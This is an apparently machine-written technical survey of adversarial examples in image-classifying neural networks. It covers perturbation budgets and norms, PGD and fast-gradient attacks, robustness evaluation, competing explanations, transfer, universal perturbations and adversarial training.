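# Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks: Causes, Human Comparison and the Effect of Model Size

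## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-studied examples are photographs. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but a neural network that classified the original correctly puts the copy in a different class, often with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 3,000 papers on the subject.

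In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye altered a photograph of a cat so that Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, would label it "guacamole", a class he picked arbitrarily. He allowed each colour value in the picture to change by at most 2 steps on its scale of 0 to 255, and ran a search for 100 rounds. The losses his program printed correspond to a probability for guacamole of about 1.5% after ten rounds, 56% after twenty and 99% after a hundred. He reports that the final image is visually indistinguishable from the original.

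Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist and whether larger networks are more or less vulnerable to them. They also disagree about whether this vulnerability is a flaw, since the network may be responding to real patterns in the data that people ignore. To make these disputes precise, we have to define what counts as a successful attack and what counts as resisting one.

### Images as points, classes as regions

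A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Two datasets are common throughout the field, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. Each is 32 pixels square, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains larger photographs, and its usual version has 1,000 classes. At the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, each image has 150,528 numbers. An image in either dataset is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers.

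For each point the network computes one raw score per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit is its prediction. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A network's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck give cat a probability of about 94%. Multiplying all three by 100 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to exactly 100%. Confidence therefore depends partly on the scale of the logits, and high confidence doesn't protect a network against adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a network on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10. The network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average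 probability of 96.6%.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their logits tie for the highest value. An adversarial example lies just across a boundary from a correctly classified image.

### The definition and the budget

Let f be the network, x an image and y its correct label. An attack succeeds if it finds a perturbation δ, a list of changes as long as the image itself, such that

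arg max_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The left-hand condition requires the predicted class to be wrong. The right-hand condition limits the size of the change δ to the perturbation budget ε. Which changes fit within ε depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

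The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can also move every other value in the image up or down by as many as 8 steps. If all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is only 0.5, but the attacker can distribute it unevenly. It allows a change of about 127 steps to one value, or just over 2 steps to all of them. Robustness under one norm is therefore a different property from robustness under the other. For ImageNet, the benchmark by Croce and colleagues uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

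Researchers set these budgets by convention, so that the true label should stay the same under any change within them. Croce and colleagues call resistance to such changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. An attacker in the physical world may rotate the object or change the lighting, and a small ℓ∞ budget doesn't cover those changes.

### Three definitions that can come apart

The formula above compares the network's prediction on the altered image with the correct label of the original. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) noted that other papers use different comparisons, and sorted the literature into three definitions. Here, h(x) is the model's prediction, c(x) is the true label and x′ is the altered input.

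| Definition | Condition for success | What the attacker achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The model's answer changes |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The model misses the original's true label |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The model is wrong about the altered input itself |

The three definitions agree when the model was right about x and the alteration is too small to change the true label. They can disagree in other cases. If the model called a cat a dog and the alteration makes it answer "cat", the prediction has changed but the new answer is correct, so this is a successful attack only under the prediction-change definition. If the alteration turns a handwritten 3 into an 8 and the model answers "8", this is a successful attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition, because "8"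 is now the correct answer. A perfect classifier therefore has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, though it may have many under the other two.

Changing a model's answer can take many more changes to the input than making the answer wrong. Diochnos and colleagues proved results for a toy problem whose inputs are strings of random bits. Suppose the true rule gives "yes" when four particular bits are all 1, and the learned rule requires those four and sixteen more. Changing the learned rule's answer takes ten flipped bits on average. Making it wrong takes at most five, because an attacker can switch on the four bits in the true rule, which makes the correct answer "yes", and the learned rule still gives "no" as long as one of the other sixteen bits is 0. If all sixteen are 1, the attacker has to flip one of them too.

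Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that altered inputs usually come without labels, so error under this definition cannot be measured. Image benchmarks instead use the corrupted-instance condition and rely on the small perturbation budget to keep the true label fixed. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider the three definitions nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small changes. That seems right for ordinary photographs at 8/255, but it is a much less safe assumption for theorems about all possible classifiers, because some of these theorems hold under one definition and fail under another.

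### How an attack finds the perturbation

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which adapts the method used to train networks. In training, a program computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and works out how each weight should change to lower it. An attacker holds the weights fixed and works out how each pixel value should change to raise the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the following version of the search standard.

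1. Start at a random point within the budget around the image x.
2. Run the network on the current point and compute the loss for the correct label y.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction, for each pixel value, in which the loss rises.
4. Move every value by a fixed step α in its own direction.
5. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε from the original (this is the "projection"), and keep all values between 0 and 1.
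6. Go back to the second step, for a set number of rounds.

Steps two to five make one formula, where Π stands for the pulling back:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) )

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2, in units of 1/255, with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. Their method developed from simpler ones. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues that takes many small steps and clips the result.

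The attack above is untargeted, meaning that it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. Athalye used a targeted attack, which lowered the loss for "guacamole" instead of raising the loss for "cat". This reverses the sign of the step and changes the label in the formula. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks were only modestly harder in their experiments, even though an untargeted attack has 999 wrong classes to choose from. The difference shrank as image resolution rose.

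The methods above need the network's gradients, and attacks that use them are called white-box attacks. An attacker without access to the network can build an adversarial example on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the target network too. Mądry and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained on adversarial examples to make it more resistant.

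| Attack | Model supplying the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, 1 step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The same design after ordinary training | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row. Someone who tried only the last attack would have concluded that it was almost immune.

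### Robust accuracy and why it is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0% for a standard network on CIFAR-10.

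Nobody can check every perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. So researchers run attacks and count the images that survive. If an attack finds a δ that works, that image is certainly not robust. If it finds none, perhaps none exists, or perhaps the search was poor. The measured figure can only be too high. (There are also certificates, mathematical proofs that no δ within the budget works for a given image. They bound the figure from below, often by a wide margin.)

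Evaluations often searched poorly for adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can get 70% on identical pictures, so the reported figure reflected a weak attack.

PGD itself can fail in less obvious ways. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes. The first is the fixed step size α, which leaves the search stuck at a mediocre point if it is badly chosen. The second is the scale of the logits. Large logits can bring the correct class's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and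 Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero at almost every pixel value. When they divided its logits by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, the same attack estimated its robustness much more accurately.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these replaces the usual loss with a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when the logits are rescaled. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the network's outputs and uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier attacks failed. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, found a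 lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

AutoAttack's developers offered it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on it, excludes networks that have zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimization problem for each input, because such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. When someone finds a stronger attack, RobustBench lists the lower robustness figure. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. Its figures are the best available, but they are still upper bounds on the networks' true robustness.

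### Worst case and average case

"Robustness" also commonly means how often a network still classifies images correctly when they are blurred or have random noise added. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for such common corruptions, which imitate changes that occur naturally. The corruptions are plainly visible, and the score is an average over their types and severities, with no search for the change that does the most damage.

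Average-case and worst-case robustness can differ greatly for the same network and the same budget. Suppose that one in a billion perturbations within the budget changes the network's answer for an image. Random sampling will almost never hit it, so average-case robustness is close to perfect. An attacker who follows the gradient may find it in a few steps, and the image then counts as a failure in the worst-case measure. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. Random noise pushes some input values in the harmful direction and others in the opposite direction, so its expected effect along any direction is zero, whereas an attacker pushes every value in the harmful direction.

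On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, training with random noise barely changed the error rate on adversarial examples. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method. After training with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel, the error was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

A larger network may handle blur and noise better simply because it is a better classifier. That improvement alone does not show how well the network would withstand an attacker with access to its gradients.

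## 2013–2016: the first explanations

People were evading machine classifiers well before deep networks existed. Spammers reworded their messages to get past filters, and security researchers studied how an attacker could do this systematically. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of that work, uses the term "evasion" for manipulating an input to get it past a trained classifier. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the classifier's gradient to choose the changes. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), they altered a handwritten 3 so that a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, classified it as a 7. People still plainly saw a 3. Their attacks on neural networks had little success until they also moved the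 altered input towards genuine examples of the class it was meant to imitate.

### Rare pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that for image networks the changes could be almost invisible. They chose an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that made the network answer l while all pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a substitute:

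c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes, and the second is the loss for label l. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a method that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients, and searched for a value of c at which the network's answer switched to l. Unlike PGD, this search sets no fixed limit on the size of the change.

The search worked on every network and every image they tried. On AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that it classified them as "ostrich". The average distortion (the root mean square change per pixel value) was 0.0065, or less than 2 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. On MNIST, perturbations with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly.

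Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network can do well on new images when almost every one of them has a misclassified image right next to it. They suggested that adversarial examples might occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability. A test set would almost never contain a point from a pocket, but there would be a pocket near every test image, just as there is a rational number near every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned this analogy into a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A real number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, even though there are misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number.

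The analogy shows that a network can have good test results even if adversarial examples are everywhere, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues offered it only as a possibility, and one of their results fits it badly. A linear classifier has a flat boundary between any two classes, so it can't have pockets. Yet an average distortion of only 0.062 was enough to make their most accurate linear classifier on MNIST fail on every image, about the same as for two networks with hidden layers (0.058 and 0.065).

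They also calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, which is the most that the layer can magnify a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers with weights ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the layers that normalise contrast. A small product would have guaranteed that tiny perturbations have little effect, but they pointed out that a large one does not show whether the effect is large, because real perturbations may never come near the bound.

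### The linear explanation

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity. Their argument starts with a linear classifier for two classes, say cat and dog. The classifier computes a score s = w·x + b, where x holds the image's pixel values and w holds one weight for each. A positive score means cat, and the probability of cat is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the two-class form of softmax.

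A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of all the products w_i δ_i. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε lowers the score furthest by moving every value the full distance against the sign of its weight:

δ = −ε · sign(w), which lowers s by ε(|w_1| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

If the input has d pixel values and the weights have an average size of m, the drop is εmd. It grows with d, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

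Suppose the images are the size of CIFAR-10 images, so d = 3,072. Let w have a straight-line length ‖w‖₂ of 5, spread evenly across the weights, so each weight is about +0.09 or −0.09. The perturbation budget is 8/255. The classifier gives one cat picture a score of +4, which corresponds to a confidence of 98%.

| Perturbation, each value moved by 8/255 | Effect on the score | New score | Answer |
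|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | Standard deviation ε‖w‖₂ ≈ 0.16 | About 4 | Cat, 98% |
| Signs chosen against the weights | −ε‖w‖₁ ≈ −8.7 | −4.7 | Dog, 99% |

The two perturbations are equally large by either norm, but the effects of random changes mostly cancel, so the chosen signs have √3,072, or about 55, times the effect. Random noise would change the answer only if its total effect were 25 standard deviations from the mean.

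The classifier in the example is vulnerable because it adds up thousands of weak, evenly spread pieces of evidence, each of which the attacker can reverse. If a single pixel value carried the entire weight of 5, the chosen perturbation would also move the score by only 0.16.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close, because designers pick components that are easy to train. The most common one, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero. To attack a network, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss L at the image:

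δ = ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

This method, called the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step and so needs far less computation than the L-BFGS search. Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which the network GoogLeNet classified correctly with 57.7% confidence. After they altered it using ε = 0.007, equivalent to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

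They took the success of such a crude attack as evidence for their explanation. They also measured the logits of an MNIST network while increasing ε along a fixed direction. The logits changed nearly linearly with ε, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of values. Along that direction, at least, the adversarial examples formed one broad region, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they lie in fine pockets.

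Later measurements showed that the approximation is rougher than this suggests. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear inside each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed every region that the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign counterpart passes through. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line of equal length in a random direction, whereas both ends would lie in the same region if the linear explanation held literally. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the explanation's basic assumption.

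I think that is right about the literal version, though the attack itself needs much less.

The gradient at the starting image only has to give a direction that will cause a misclassification, and the success rates show that it usually does. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, reports a result that gives further reason to doubt the linear explanation. On ImageNet, the fast gradient sign method caused error rates of 63–69% for every ε from 2 to 32, on a scale of 0 to 255. In a linear model, a step 16 times as long would move the scores 16 times as far, so the error rate should have climbed.

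Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that, in networks trained to resist attacks, a path of the same length crossed up to five times fewer linear regions. These networks were therefore more linear than ordinary ones, and they were also more robust. A linear function is vulnerable only if it is steep.

### Why the wrong answers are so confident

In the worked example, the altered cat picture got a more confident answer than the original. The distance from an image to the boundary of a linear classifier is |s|/‖w‖₂. The original was 4/5 = 0.8 from the boundary on the cat side, and the altered picture is about 0.94 from it on the dog side. The softmax confidence depends only on this distance, not on how far the input is from the training data. An attacker who stops just past the boundary gets a wrong answer with low confidence, but can raise the confidence by changing the image further if the perturbation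 budget allows.

Some classifiers have little confidence in their answers when adversarial examples fool them. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each unit responds only to inputs close to a particular point. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST, it misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. They could not turn this into a practical defence because the deeper RBF networks they tried fitted even the training data poorly.

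The same property of softmax explains confident answers to images that show nothing. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to produce "fooling images", which people cannot recognise but networks classify with 99.99% confidence. One such image looks like television static and was classified as a lion. Goodfellow and colleagues produced similar errors without an elaborate search. They fed random noise to a CIFAR-10 network, and for 93.4% of the samples it gave some class a probability above one half. The network classified about half of these samples as frogs and none as airplanes. An RBF network trained on MNIST made no such errors.

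Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input x makes a ReLU network arbitrarily confident in its prediction. The network has finitely many linear regions, so as the scaling factor α grows, αx eventually stays inside one of them. There the logits equal αVx + a, for a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to α, and the softmax probability of the leading class approaches 100%. The proof requires only that no two rows of V are identical, which is true of practically any trained network. For RBF networks, they proved that the probabilities approach an even split far from the data.

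Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be moved infinitely far away. Adversarial examples also lie very close to real data. The theorem explains how confidence can grow without supporting evidence, but not why a boundary runs so close to ordinary photographs.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin took up that question after rejecting the linear explanation. Their main objection was that adding pixels increases the score itself as well as the change a perturbation makes to it, because both are sums over pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio between the two stays constant.

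They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s, enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it fail on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so having about fifty times as many dimensions did not make the classifier easier to attack.

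The worked example shows where the disagreement lies. The attack succeeds once ε exceeds 4/‖w‖₁, which is about 3.7 steps out of 255. In other words, the example assumes a classifier whose evidence averages fewer than 4 steps per pixel value. Given that assumption the attack must work, but high dimension alone doesn't make the assumption true. Enlarging a digit adds pixels that repeat what their neighbours already show, so the evidence per pixel stays the same. (From 2018 other researchers proposed a different role for dimension, through concentration of measure, the tendency in many high-dimensional spaces for nearly every point to lie close to any set of substantial size.)

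Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with 10,000 dimensions and no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The support vector machine gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. An attacker can change its answer only by making the black half lighter than mid-grey, at which point a person would change their answer too.

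In their own explanation, real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A classifier's boundary has to cut the sheet between the classes, but training on images from the sheet barely constrains the angle of the cut. Imagine cats at the point (−1, 0) and dogs at (1, 0), with almost no variation in the vertical direction. A vertical boundary through the middle separates them and is a distance of 1 from each. A boundary tilted 89 degrees from vertical separates them equally well, but it passes within 0.02 of both, so a tiny vertical push changes the classifier's answer.

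They calculated the effect of such a tilt when the variance along one direction is a millionth of the variance along the other. If the boundary tilts from 9 to 81 degrees, only 0.2% of the data change class, so test accuracy would barely change. But the distance from the class centres to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth of what it was.

Tanay and Griffin attributed the boundary's tilt to overfitting, meaning that a classifier fits accidental details of its training data. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise and trained two support vector machines. The boundary hardly tilted in the one trained with regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting every example, but tilted by 97% of a right angle in the one trained without it. The perturbations that fooled the unregularised classifier were faint and looked like random noise, much like those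 that fool GoogLeNet, even though this classifier was linear. On ordinary MNIST, boundaries also tilted more when regularisation was weaker, and the most tilted ones had higher test error.

They suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks come from a nonlinear version of the same process, and that better regularisation might remove them. Another of their experiments casts doubt on this remedy. They rescaled the MNIST data so that every direction had equal variance, a common preprocessing step, and chose the regularisation that gave the best performance. The test error was a respectable 1.5%, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change the classifier's answer. Evidently, a classifier can be extremely tilted without the poor test results that usually reveal overfitting.

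The tilted-boundary explanation remains plausible, though it is better supported for linear classifiers than for deep ones. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) uses it to conjecture that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt. In 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still listed it with local linearity among the proposed explanations, and described the origins of adversarial attacks as "mysterious".

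### Transfer and universal perturbations

Any explanation also has to account for transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained three networks on the halves. They made adversarial examples for one network and tested them on the other two, first with the smallest perturbation that fooled the original network and then with a larger one in the same direction.

| Alteration (average size) | Error of the attacked network | Error of a different design, same half | Error of the same design, other half |
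|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation (0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Enlarged perturbation (0.1) | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations that fooled one network transferred poorly to the network trained on other images, probably because they only just crossed the first network's decision boundary. Larger perturbations in the same directions fooled the second network on 43% of the digits, about 16 times the rate for random noise. Both networks were therefore vulnerable to changes in some of the same directions, although their boundaries lay at slightly different distances from the images.

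Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks often make the same wrong prediction too. They generated adversarial examples for a deep MNIST network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network and the deep network, the figure was only 54.3%. The researchers proposed that networks learn roughly what a linear classifier would learn from the same data, and so share its weaknesses. They acknowledged that this doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

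*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single perturbation can change a network's answer on most images. The algorithm starts with a perturbation v set to zero and goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding v already changes the network's answer, it moves on to the next image. Otherwise, it finds the smallest extra change that pushes the perturbed image across a decision boundary, adds this to v, and trims v if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats the pass until v changes the answer on the desired share of images.

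They ran it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 10 on a 0–255 scale, and tested the results on 50,000 new photographs. For each of six networks, a single perturbation changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the answers. These figures use the prediction-change definition, so they include some images that the network had already misclassified. A perturbation made from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's answers. The perturbations also transferred between networks, with the one made for VGG-19 changing at least 53% of the answers of each of the other five.

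Most of the altered images ended up in a small number of "dominant" classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images. A linear model would show a similar pattern, because adding v changes each class's logit by an amount that doesn't depend on the image. Every image therefore moves towards the same few classes. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014 that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the point it starts from, and that perturbations should therefore carry over from one image to another.

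Universal perturbations are strong evidence against scattered pockets. If each image had its own tiny pockets in unrelated places, adding the same perturbation to 50,000 photographs would not move most of them into one. Adversarial examples also transfer between networks, so the accidents of a single training run are unlikely to explain them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by averaging the predictions of twelve MNIST networks that had started from different random weights. Averaging should cancel individual quirks, but the combined networks still misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples designed against the whole group and 87.9% of those designed against just one member.

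Overfitting to particular training images is also a poor explanation, because the two halves of MNIST had no images in common. The tilted boundary could still explain transfer, since both halves contain the same kind of digits and so vary little in the same directions, which could make two networks' boundaries tilt the same way. Transfer is also compatible with later explanations, in which networks learn the same predictive features from similar data or pack their features into overlapping directions (superposition) in similar ways.

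## From 2017: training against attacks

If ordinary training leaves a network open to attack, an obvious remedy is to train it on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this in 2014, using their one-step method. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues restated the idea as an optimisation problem. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small over images x and labels y. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered every image:

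min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation δ within the budget. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss. If the inner maximum were close to zero for an image, no perturbation within the budget could make the network misclassify it. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with PGD. On CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows.

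1. Take a small batch of training images and run 7 steps of PGD on each against the current network.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower it.
4. Throw the altered images away. When the same photographs come round again, the network will have changed and they need a new attack.

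An ordinary training step runs the network forwards once and computes gradients backwards once. Each PGD step repeats both, so this version takes about eight times as much computation. On MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps, it takes about 41 times as much.

The third step treats the altered images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points with nearly equal losses and no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

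### Small and wide networks

Mądry and colleagues expected adversarial training to need larger networks. A robust classifier has to keep each image and a whole box of altered images around it on the correct side of its boundary, which may require a more complicated boundary than separating the original images alone.

They tested this on MNIST with ε = 0.3, starting with a tiny network (two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, then 64 hidden units) and repeatedly doubling its size. Under ordinary training, even small networks learned to classify digits accurately. When trained against PGD, the small networks gave the same answer for every image. A larger network with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units, trained the same way, classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the hardest attack.

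On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide.

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Unaltered images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Simple | One-step attacks | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Wide | One-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
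| Simple | PGD attacks | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Without adversarial training, the wide network had almost no defence against PGD. With adversarial training, the extra width raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points and clean accuracy by 7.9 points, so on CIFAR-10 the added capacity mostly restored clean accuracy that adversarial training had reduced. From 2019, researchers disputed whether robustness has to reduce clean accuracy. The MNIST result is better evidence that size matters, because adversarial training failed altogether on MNIST below a certain size. Together, the results suggest that the effect of size depends on the training method. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that Kurakin and colleagues had already found capacity important for adversarial training on ImageNet. Two widths on one dataset can't establish a trend, but later researchers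 measured scaling laws for adversarial training over far larger ranges.

The middle rows show the results of training against an attack that is too weak. Both networks classified images altered by the one-step attack more accurately than clean ones, but they classified no images correctly under PGD. The one-step attack produces such a narrow set of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them instead of learning to resist attack.

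### Robust on the training images only

The wide network's 45.8% is its accuracy on test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported that a similar network classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of test images correctly without an attack, so it had learned to classify new photographs but often failed when they were attacked. Lack of capacity can't explain this, since the network was large enough to fit the attacked training images. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that it had too few images to learn from.

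They proved that this can happen in a simple model. An image is a list of d numbers and belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability. The average image of one class is θ, that of the other is −θ, and every individual image adds independent Gaussian noise g to each number:

x = yθ + σg,  with ‖θ‖₂ ≈ √d and σ = c·d^(1/4)

Here c is a small constant. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, so in high dimensions the noise in any single number is larger than the signal.

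One labelled image is still enough to learn a classifier with an error of at most 1%. The classifier's weights w are the image multiplied by its label. On a new image, the signal adds about d to the score for the correct class, because all the products θ_i² are positive. The products of noise with noise have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about σ²√d = c²d, which is small compared with d if c is small.

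An attacker can undo this cancellation. The best perturbation lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, as in the linear classifier of 2014. Weights copied from one image are mostly noise of size σ, so the score drops by roughly εσd. This drop is larger than a score of d once ε exceeds about 1/σ. Averaging n labelled images shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The classifier then withstands the attack if εσ/√n is below about 1, so n must exceed roughly ε²σ², or c²ε²√d.

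Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid the need for more images. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d images, up to a constant, the expected robust error of any algorithm is close to 50%, no better than guessing. For a fixed ε, the number of images therefore has to grow roughly as √d, which is 55 for inputs with as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for ImageNet at its common size. Because the constants are unknown, these figures show how the requirement grows but can't predict how many images are needed.

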